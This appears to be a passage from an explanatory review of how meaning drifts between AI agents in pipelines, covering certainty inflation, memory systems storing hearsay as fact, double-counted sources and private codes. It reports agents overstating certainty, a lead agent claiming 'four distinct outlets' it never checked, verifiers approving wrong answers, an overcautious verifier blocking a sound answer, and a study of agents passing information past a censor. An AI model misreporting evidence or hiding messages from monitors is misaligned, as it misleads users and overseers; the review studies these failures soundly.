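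To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person. But because people often disagree on this question, its verdict on a single sentence means little, although an average over hundreds of sentences can still be informative.

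In a preliminary test, the judge also found a difference in certainty in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, nine of them upward. Errors at that rate can't explain distortion in half of all rewrites, but they could explain a fair share of the distortion where the measured rate is only 20%.

### How often models change certainty

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences contained uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones for *The New York Times*, and simplified the medical ones for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed a sentence's certainty, and how many raised it for every one that lowered it.

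| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
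| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When paraphrasing, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One X-ray report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. Llama was the main exception. It lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

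These averages understate the risk to hedged claims. Among the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the findings sound more certain. Such claims also do the most harm if a later agent treats them as settled.

The news rewrites had the highest rates, about 75% for two models. Those models adopted the style of science journalism, with phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered". Style is probably only part of the reason, because the judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings. Those writers, however, had more context and different aims.

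Differences in the instructions may explain part of the gap between science and medicine. The prompt for paraphrasing science required models to avoid copying phrases but didn't mention preserving the meaning. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences required them to keep all clinical information and add no new interpretations, and four of the five models had their lowest rates with it. Belem and colleagues also suggest that models fall back on familiar wording for scientific claims because their training data contains many of them, but it contains nothing about a particular patient. They tested whether a model's belief in a claim predicted how it would change the claim's certainty and found no meaningful correlation.

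Larger models in the same families did not consistently preserve certainty better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news rewrites, fewer than Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of all the rewrites and lowered it about twice as often. The upward bias is common, but a developer can't assume a particular model has it.

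### Repeated paraphrases and attempted fixes

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in a row, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. For X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five, while the share with lower certainty stayed nearly flat. If every paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of permanently raising a sentence's certainty, the share after five would be 67%, so some sentences seem less likely to change than others. The shift may have continued because the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, which left more for later paraphrases to remove.

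In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, certainty moved towards a moderate level instead of rising in general, but a hedged claim still ended up sounding more certain than it should.

Prompts that told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" helped somewhat. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate for scientific text fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The certainty instruction made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This removes the overall bias, which matters to someone who reads thousands of outputs, but the paraphrases still raised certainty in 19.4% of cases. These prompts would therefore give only modest help to a developer who needs to preserve one important hedge.

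Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. But in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains, a temperature close to zero preserved facts better. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect facts could therefore lose more hedges.

Whole documents are closer to the notes that agents write. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The rate is lower and the bias much stronger, which would fit summaries that drop hedges to save space. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human readers, so they treat the result as initial evidence.

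### From a remark to a database entry

The sales scenario in *EAIR* shows the same change in a pipeline. In one run, a finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean toward supporting an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. The summary leaves out this limitation, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

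Errors in the approval status most often first appeared in the database's status field. A field with a few fixed values probably has no option for "one manager seems to be in favour", so the agent has to pick something more definite. However, in 60 of the 96 runs where wrong information appeared at some handoff, later steps stopped it from reaching the customer.

Agents that work across many sessions often rely on memory products, which use a language model to extract short statements from conversations and store them as facts. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how these products handle hearsay. In the main task, an agent decides whether to grant a user's access requests based on a stored statement about the user's role.

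Such a system can go wrong without being attacked. In one test, a conversation mentioned a user's promotion to administrator, and the company later reversed the promotion in a session that the memory never received. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, stored the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent then wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the entry and the agent made no such errors. This is mainly a problem of outdated information, since the original remark was true at the time.

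A test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence that storage removes doubt. Zep turned rumours into plain facts in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims, but it never turned "probably" into a fact. Kwon also reports that mem0 and LangMem converted all five versions of a casual test remark into confident statements, but this is weaker evidence because none of the versions contained a hedge to remove.

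### Which wording protects a claim

Kwon then skipped the memory product and gave agents the same false claim about a user's role in different wordings. The table shows the percentage of requests the agents wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
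| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% depends only on the mix of requests, because every model granted whatever the false role would have allowed. Adding "reportedly" did almost nothing to stop the models from acting on the claim. In the explanations Kwon checked, GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty the word expresses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19, for example by noting that nobody had verified the role, but still granted the request. So when an agent acknowledges doubt, a developer can't tell whether that doubt will affect its decision.

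Stronger models may handle hearsay better. With GPT-5.4, wrong grants averaged 5% across three kinds of hearsay wording, compared with 27% to 54% for the five models in the table. Agents accepted a confident claim about as readily with an attribution as without one, even when the attribution was false.

An "unverified" label next to a stored fact was unreliable too. Agents wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests with the label, down from 72% without it. Kwon attributes this to the label leaving a confident assertion intact, so an agent can use the assertion and ignore the label. An agent can drop the last word of "Battery life: 15 hours (unverified)" and still have a complete claim, but it has to reword "Battery life might be as long as 15 hours" to remove the doubt. The comparison is imperfect because most tests of wording did not use a memory product. "Recorded but never verified" also worked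 well, although it resembles a label.

Kwon also told the fact-extraction model to keep hedges and attributions in the stored statement. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements users had made confidently. By contrast, agents told not to trust the memory referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct.

These were small, constructed tests in which the stored claim was usually the agent's only information, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. For important decisions, Kwon favors adding a second source. When the three models tested could consult a reliable staff directory, they all decided every request correctly.

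### One guess that looks like several confirmations

A second source helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose three agents write a specification sheet, a comparison table and an FAQ, all from the hardware team's message. A fourth agent checks the product page against these documents, finds 15 hours in each, and concludes that three sources confirm the figure, even though all three took it from the same guess.

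The size of the error depends on how closely the reports are related. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and any single report is right 65% of the time. After one report in favour of the claim, its probability is 65%. After three independent reports, it is

$$\frac{0.65^3}{0.65^3 + 0.35^3} \approx 0.86$$

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65%. Most cases in a pipeline probably fall between copies and independent reports, for instance when three agents interpret the same test log and each make some mistakes of their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence such reports provide. When the correlation between their errors is 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.7 independent ones, which gives a probability of 74%. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.3, which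 gives 69%.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how badly double counting can distort combined estimates. Language-model agents extracted estimates from the same synthetic evidence, and a formula that treated them as independent combined them into a range of likely values. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because each new report narrowed the range without adding much information. Since a formula combined the estimates, the experiment doesn't show whether a language model reading the reports would make the same mistake.

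In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, together with reports from invented news outlets. In some versions, a note explained that all the reports came from one story. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings | Three different wordings with the note |
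|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

Without the note, accepting the claims isn't clearly a mistake, since a reader can't tell whether the outlets did their own reporting. The results with the note are more worrying, because the two small models had been told there was only one source and still accepted far more claims than they did after a single report. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the identical copies but accepted 36% of the claims when the wording varied. Agents rarely copy each other word for word, so the varied wording is closer to what happens in a pipeline.

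Other studies differ on how well models handle repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even though they could recognize the connection when asked separately. Both findings could be true if models notice repeated wording more readily than they act on a shared origin.

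Telling a model to count each source once can improve or worsen its estimates, depending on the model and on how closely the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to four recent models along with reports from two sources. When the reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates got worse because they discarded useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of those cases, yet its estimates moved slightly closer to the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports were independent or only weakly related, and better when they were closely related or exact copies.

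A developer therefore has to know where the reports came from, which may not be clear from the text alone. Bara proves that no method given only the reports can always distinguish copies from independent confirmation, because identical texts can arise either way. In one of Bara's tests, a program grouped reports by similarity to estimate the number of separate sources. Changing the wording changed the estimate by 1.4 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

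### Evidence from agent systems

There is little direct evidence that agent pipelines mistake one guess for several confirmations. In 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* described how agreement could grow along a chain even if no agent was confident at first, but it analyzed possible risks and did not measure this effect. *EAIR* includes false corroboration from a shared origin among its 13 risks, but its experiments cover five others.

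*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes one case that is the clearest example from a running system. A lead agent wrote in its report, "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". It had accepted another agent's quotations from the websites without opening any of the pages itself. The four outlets may well have been independent, but the lead agent's only evidence for this was the other agent's message.

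Two experiments studied a related problem, in which agents were deliberately deceived. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had five agents analyze the same misleading selection of true posts. A majority vote among the agents accepted unsupported claims more than half the time, as did a judge that reviewed their reports. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. Because the deception was deliberate, these studies don't show how often an honest guess gains support in this way, but they suggest that adding agents is a poor safeguard when all of them depend on the same material.

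Repetition may also make the original mistake harder to find, since *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that errors become less detectable as agents transform them. One response, used in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), is to record the origin of each claim as agents pass it on. In the battery example, such a record would show the fourth agent that all three documents took the figure from one message, but the results with Metales and colleagues' note suggest that some models would still count the figure three times.

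## Agents that read the same message differently

The meaning of a message can change between agents even when its wording stays the same. How an agent interprets a message depends on its role, its instructions, the data it can access and the model it runs on, so two agents can interpret the same sentence as different tasks. In the battery message, for example, comparing the texts would not reveal that the writing agent had taken "figure" to mean a chart.

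### Valid values with two meanings

Suppose a shop's support agent sends tickets to an agent at the company that hosts the shop's website. One ticket contains these two fields.

| Field | Value | What the shop means | What the hosting company takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 | The site is down, and someone must respond within 15 minutes | Put this first in next week's plan |
| Status | approved | A manager has agreed to pay for the fix | The security team has reviewed the fix, so it can go live |

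The site stays down until next week, and then an unreviewed fix goes live. The hosting company's software accepted the ticket because it matched a schema, which lists the fields a ticket must have and the values each may take. Priority must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and status must be "submitted", "approved" or "rejected". The schema restricts the form of a value, but its meaning depends on who sets it and what people do next, and the ticket includes neither. Exchanging schemas in advance wouldn't help, because the two companies' schemas could be identical.

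TechRadar's *Why AI agents misread data across company boundaries* describes the same failure between Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work. An agent assumes that "Priority" means the same in both, so an urgent incident misses its deadline while the agent reports that it is being handled. The article is an opinion piece by a software vendor's chief executive and documents no actual case, but it usefully points out that a correct mapping can become wrong later, because one company can change what a field means without causing an error in the other's system.

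### Writing the definitions down

The simplest remedy is to send the meaning instead of the code, because an agent can understand "Respond within 15 minutes" without knowing the shop's priority scale. For messages that must stay short, *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes that agents first agree on a numbered version of a shared set of definitions and then check every message against it. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), A2A, an existing protocol for communication between agents, enforces no common vocabulary but lets a receiver ask about an ambiguous request before acting on it.

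Written definitions can lead models to look at the data less, a problem these designs don't address. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of the data they had to analyze, covering units, ambiguous names and how the tables relate. Across 1,514 tasks, the descriptions raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for the two models that tended to give up early. For the three strongest models, accuracy stayed about the same (−0.4 points), partly because they looked at the data less. Given the descriptions, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped using its tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. In the runs where the strongest models stopped looking at the data, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

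The descriptions had misled the agent in only 2 of 100 cases in which a strong model's answer went from right to wrong. Shared definitions are therefore probably most useful for things an agent cannot find out by looking, such as what another company means by "approved".

A definition can also leave unclear what a word covers. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in four calls. When it worked in a team, the verifying agent refused to accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as data about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that the answer could not be determined. The table had the same label in both cases, and the stricter reading of it is not absurd.

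### Pointing instead of describing

*G2CP* replaces descriptions with identifiers. In its example, one agent in a maintenance pipeline finds a "bearing failure" and asks a second for the repair procedure. The second retrieves the procedure for another type of bearing, and a third estimates costs from the wrong parts list. With *G2CP*, the agents share a graph, a set of records connected by labelled links. The first agent tells the second to start at part B-4521 and follow the "addressed by" links for one step. On 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the format cut the tokens agents exchanged by 73% and improved task accuracy by 34% over free text.

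The paper proves that an operation always gives the same result on the same graph, whichever agent runs it. This guarantee doesn't cover the step before the message exists, when a language model turns the user's words into an identifier. If the model picks the identifier for the wrong bearing, every later agent will retrieve the same wrong procedure.

Somebody also has to decide which records refer to the same object. *G2CP* does this once, when the graph is built, with automatic matching and a check by experts. Doing it in one place helps within a company, but two companies seldom share a graph. Earlier formal languages for agents ran into this problem because each side brought its own vocabulary. The format also suits facts better than requirements. None of its seven message types forbids an action until a condition is met, so the constraint in the battery message would have no obvious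 place.

### One question, five models

Agents can interpret the same message differently even when they have the same role and data. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) sent 6,629 short factual questions to five open-weight models. To find out how a model had understood a question, they asked it to choose among a description of the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "none of these". The wrong task might be to name a category when the intended task was to name a particular person or thing.

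Qwen3.6 misread 1.7% of the questions and Nemotron-3 Nano misread 10.7%. Much of the difference arose because Nemotron tended to choose the last option. When the right answer was one of the first two options, the worst model still misread questions 3.8 times as often as the best.

Checking the answers was not a reliable way to detect these misreadings. In 56.4% of all cases, a model understood the question but still answered it incorrectly. Of the misread questions, 32% still received an answer that passed the automatic check.

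Rewriting the questions reduced misreadings from 4.16% to 2.31% in a further test. Nearly all of the rewrites kept the original question and added a line stating the required output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." Tailoring the rewrite to the model that would read it made almost no difference (2.30%). Yang and colleagues also let the sender ask the receiver a test question first, which lowered the rate only from 3.84% to 3.79%. For messages like these, a developer can state the required output without studying each receiving model. Handoff notes are longer and can be misread in more places, so the error rates and the improvement could be quite different for them.

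Agents running the same model can still interpret a signal differently. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a player could switch a light on or off as a signal, or take a penalty to reveal the answer. Many agents treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" standing for "cat", but their partners did not always use the same code. The agents identified revealing as safe but still avoided it because of the penalty.

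### Changing the model in mid-conversation

A service may switch models during a conversation, such as after an upgrade or when a provider fails. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (ICLR 2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write every turn except the last and a second model write the last. They tried all pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model's result when it wrote every turn itself.

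The second model received the full history, so no information was lost in the handoff. Even so, 16 of the 72 switches changed the score significantly on one benchmark and 18 did on the other, compared with about four expected by chance on each. Some switches raised the score and others lowered it. On Multi-IF, which adds instructions about format and length at each turn, the share of fully successful conversations changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

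The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 began and the much weaker GPT-5 nano finished. That gain partly reflects Sonnet's own work, because the score also depends on how well the first model followed the earlier instructions.

The other benchmark, CoQA, is better evidence about reading because it scores only the final answer. Its questions are about a passage that stays in view throughout. Scores changed less there, by at most about four points in either direction on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes relies on what earlier answers settled, such as whom a pronoun refers to, without returning to the passage. If the first model took "she" to mean the wrong sister, the second would then repeat the mistake. The explanation is plausible, but the study measured only scores, not how the models interpreted the text.

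*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a clearer disagreement over a single record. The record stated that an earlier agent had already updated an order's address, which left only the final report to submit. Claude checked the order and submitted the report, while Qwen repeated the update and never submitted the report. Such repetition seems rare. Of the 19 tasks whose records explicitly listed a completed update, this was the only one in which any model repeated the update, and both Qwen and DeepSeek did so.

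### An engineer, a designer and a product manager

Roles give agents different reasons to keep or drop a detail. In the advertising experiment by Huang and colleagues, an engineer agent interpreted a technical report on a product. A designer agent turned that interpretation into advertising copy without seeing the report, and a product manager agent polished the copy without seeing the report or the interpretation. Each agent's instructions covered its own job and didn't mention preserving the meaning.

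GPT-5 then compared each final advertisement with the report and gave it a drift score from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (invented claims). Scores of 4 to 6 meant the advertisement omitted important limits, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. Scores of 7 and 8 meant severe inaccuracies, such as turning a laboratory result of 15 hours of battery life into a general promise.

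The experiment covered five products with three runs each. The mean scores were 5.67 for one product, 6.33 for three and 7.33 for the last. Huang and colleagues coded 61 separate changes: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

They attribute the drift to agents working without access to the original report, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not include a single agent that wrote an advertisement directly from the full report. Such an agent would probably also leave out test conditions and call a fast chip "extremely fast", since omission and exaggeration, which make up 56 of the 61 changes, are ordinary features of advertising. If it had scored 6, the three handoffs would have added almost nothing, and if it had scored 2, they would account for most of the drift. The experiment does show that this pipeline produced misleading advertisements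 for all five products, which is reason enough to check the final copy against the report.

### Questions that nobody asks

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o asked which meaning the user intended when it received ambiguous requests directly. The researchers then built two pipelines with the same model. In one, a planner turned a travel request into an itinerary for four booking agents. In the other, a parser turned a trading request into orders for two agents to execute.

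The model never asked for clarification in either pipeline. It chose one of the many places called Springfield, connected Rhode Island with the Greek island of Rhodes, and turned an unspecified "trade" into an order to buy. In two of the four scenarios, the receiving agents also had enough information to notice the ambiguity, but they didn't ask either.

The 0% and 100% failure rates each come from only three runs, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. The pipelines differed from the single agent in more than the number of agents, because each agent in a pipeline could speak only once and had to produce an itinerary or an order. A single agent given the planner's instructions might have been just as unlikely to ask.

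Tests by Sourati and colleagues suggest that newer models have a milder form of the problem. The researchers compared single agents with teams in which a planner delegated to specialists and a verifier checked the results. The three strongest models expressed uncertainty less often in teams than alone, and their accuracy was 5 points lower. Most of that loss came from tasks that combined a database with documents and web searches. But teamwork also did more harm when a question was underspecified, because the agents stopped stating the assumptions behind their answers. The verifiers approved 87% of the strong models' wrong answers. It seems sensible to explicitly instruct agents to ask for clarification, or at least to write down the reading they chose, but they also need a way to reach someone who knows the answer.

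### Having the receiver restate the task

People often check that they understand each other. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this as building common ground, the knowledge that people in a conversation believe they share. As *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes it, one person presents something and the other accepts it, and both try to keep their combined effort low. A contribution becomes part of the common ground only once there is enough evidence that it was understood. A nod may be enough for a lunch order, but a phone number usually needs to be repeated.

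The sender of a handoff note has often stopped working by the time the receiver reads it, so nobody is there to accept or correct the receiver's interpretation. Language models also check interpretations less often: *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which they were 77.5% less likely than people to include such checks in a dialogue. Human conversation contains a repair about every 1.4 minutes, according to research cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026).

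A developer can expose misunderstandings by having the receiving agent restate the task before acting. The restatement must be specific enough to show how the agent interpreted the message. If a hosting company's agent tells a shop's agent, "I will treat this as Priority 1", the shop's agent can't tell whether they both mean the same thing by "Priority 1". The reply "I will put this first in next week's plan" would reveal the misunderstanding.

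Pilots repeat air traffic instructions for this reason, and *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) tests whether models can judge such repetitions. In one of its examples, a controller clears an aircraft to "climb FL250 before ALPHA" and the pilot answers "climb FL250". Every word of the answer is correct, but it omits the condition on when to complete the climb. Adding filler words to an answer is harmless.

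Someone who knows the source has to judge the restatement. In the simulated software projects of *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent interviews a customer and then submits a list of requirements. A separate model compares each line with the customer's facts and passes any corrections to the next stage. A fact doesn't count as understood if any line contradicts it, even when another line states it correctly. This is a good rule for handoffs too, because the next agent might act on either line.

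The multiple-choice test used by Yang and colleagues is a kind of restatement that takes less effort to check, because software can score it. But someone has to think of the wrong reading in advance, and a tester who knew that "approved" could refer to a budget would probably have fixed the ticket already.

### Private terms

Agents that work together for a long time could also develop terms that outsiders misread. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) created conditions in which this could happen. One agent sees the symptoms of an invented alien, another has the treatment manual, and every character they exchange uses up one second of their limited time. Between rounds, some pairs could discuss at any length how to communicate better.

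Pairs of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 agents often invented codes when they had 150 characters per round and access to these discussions. In one GPT-5.4 run, "@L12gA" meant a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces of the alien, starting on the left. With 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English. Two older open-weight models never developed a code, and even the stronger models failed in most of the runs with the 150-character limit.

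The researchers then replaced one member of each pair after 14 rounds. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions that had defined the terms. Newcomers did better when they had read more rounds, but results varied widely between codes. One GPT-5.4 team's success rate rose from 85% of rounds with the original pair to 97% with a newcomer, while an Opus 4.7 team's fell from 94% to 55%.

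Many newcomers asked what a term meant, for instance by sending "P7?". With more history, they asked less about terms built from recognizable parts but asked about arbitrary ones just as often. A summary that keeps "P7" but drops its definition would put the next agent in the newcomer's position, possibly without a colleague to ask.

Agents can cooperate without developing private terms. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents repeatedly described abstract shapes to each other. People in this game soon shorten a long description to something like "the dinosaur". The agents identified the shape in 95% of rounds, but their descriptions did not get shorter. They used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. Their wording overlapped as much with that of agents they had never been paired with as with their partner's.

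Huang and colleagues likewise found no private code in ten runs in which GPT-4o mini tried to pass a number to another agent past a censor. Those agents had neither a strong model nor an open channel for agreeing on a code. A pipeline is therefore unlikely to develop a code by accident if it has no tight length limits and no place to negotiate terms. A developer who sets a strict character limit on notes to save money brings the pipeline somewhat closer to the conditions in *GlossoGen*.

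### Topic and meaning on Moltbook

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, February 2026) examines language change on a much larger scale, on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. The researchers used a model to turn each post into a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each day. After an initial burst of activity, the daily averages became almost identical, while individual posts remained very different from each other. New words and phrases kept appearing as old ones disappeared.

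These measurements mostly track topics. A post about databases gets different numbers from a post about religion, so a stable average means that the mix of topics stayed about the same. Suppose every agent began to write "approved" for requests that had only been submitted. The posts would look the same as before, and the model that produces the numbers never changes, so the average would not move even though "approved" now meant something different to every agent.

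Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, tracked how the use of individual words changed over eight weeks. For each week, they computed a position for every word from the words that appeared near it, then measured how far it moved from one week to the next. The average movement was 0.226 on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, compared with 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on a Taiwanese forum. On the human forums, how far a word moved in one period also helped predict how far it moved in the next, which the researchers take as a sign that usage builds on earlier conventions. They found no significant pattern of this kind on Moltbook.

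However, a word's neighbours can change because people have started to discuss something else, so this measure still mixes topic with meaning. Lin and colleagues also used a second method, which compares how a word is used in individual sentences. Moltbook scored only 15% higher than Reddit on this method (0.093 and 0.081), compared with almost 90% higher on the first. The two methods barely agreed on which words had changed most (a correlation of about 0.1). The twofold difference in the headline result therefore depends heavily on the choice of method.

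The proposed cause is uncertain too. Lin and colleagues argue that meanings don't settle because the agents keep no memory between interactions, but Li and colleagues list Moltbook as a platform whose agents do have memory. Agents on Moltbook also share no task, so an unusual use of a word has few consequences and they have little reason to correct it. A more direct test of meaning would be to give agents from the first and eighth weeks the same instruction and compare what they do.

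## How small changes add up over a long workflow

A handoff that loses 5% of a message may seem good enough, but a long task can contain dozens of handoffs. The simplest way to estimate the total loss is to assume that every step keeps the same share $r$ of the content that reaches it. After $n$ steps, the share left is

$$r^n$$

If each step keeps 95% of the meaning it receives, about 77% of the original is left after five steps, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. If each step keeps 99%, about 82% is left after twenty steps.

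The formula assumes that all content is equally easy to lose and that lost content never returns. It overestimated how much X-ray sentences changed when Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase them five times. A better test needs to run for more steps and repeat the same measurement along the way.

### Ten round trips in 52 professions

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports such a test. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each set comes with 5 to 10 reversible editing tasks. In one accounting task, the model splits a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Perfect editing would restore the original ledger, so the researchers can score the result against it without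 writing a reference answer for every edit.

They chained ten of these round trips, 20 interactions in total, and scored the document after each one. A separate program for each domain breaks the document into parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it a lot.

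All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished at 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. The average loss across all models was 50%. Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models edited it almost without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

A 25% loss includes both missing content and content that is still there but wrong. Missing elements accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models, but 70% to 73% for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano. Checking a document's length would therefore work best on the weakest models, which developers are least likely to use.

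These results are direct evidence about repeated, independent edits, and only indirect evidence about agents that communicate with each other. Each interaction is a new call to the model, which receives the current documents and a complete instruction from the researchers, but no history or messages from other agents. The instructions don't pass through the model, so only the documents can drift. The experiment resembles a pipeline whose agents take turns editing a shared specification. It doesn't test whether one agent would misread another's summary of that specification.

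### Testing the constant rate

The score after the first round trip gives an estimate of $r$, and the formula then predicts the score after ten.

| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
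| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 14% | 35.5% |

All 19 models ended above the prediction because the losses shrank over time. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip and, in the tenth, 99.2% of what remained.

One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard documents. If $r$ differs between documents, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^n] \ge (\mathbb{E}[r])^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over documents. The average amount left after $n$ steps is at least as large as the average rate would predict. Suppose that 70% of documents come through every round trip unharmed, while the other 30% keep only 81% of their content each time. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as for GPT-5.4. After ten, the hard documents have only 12% left but the easy ones are still intact, so the average is 74%, close to the observed 71.5%.

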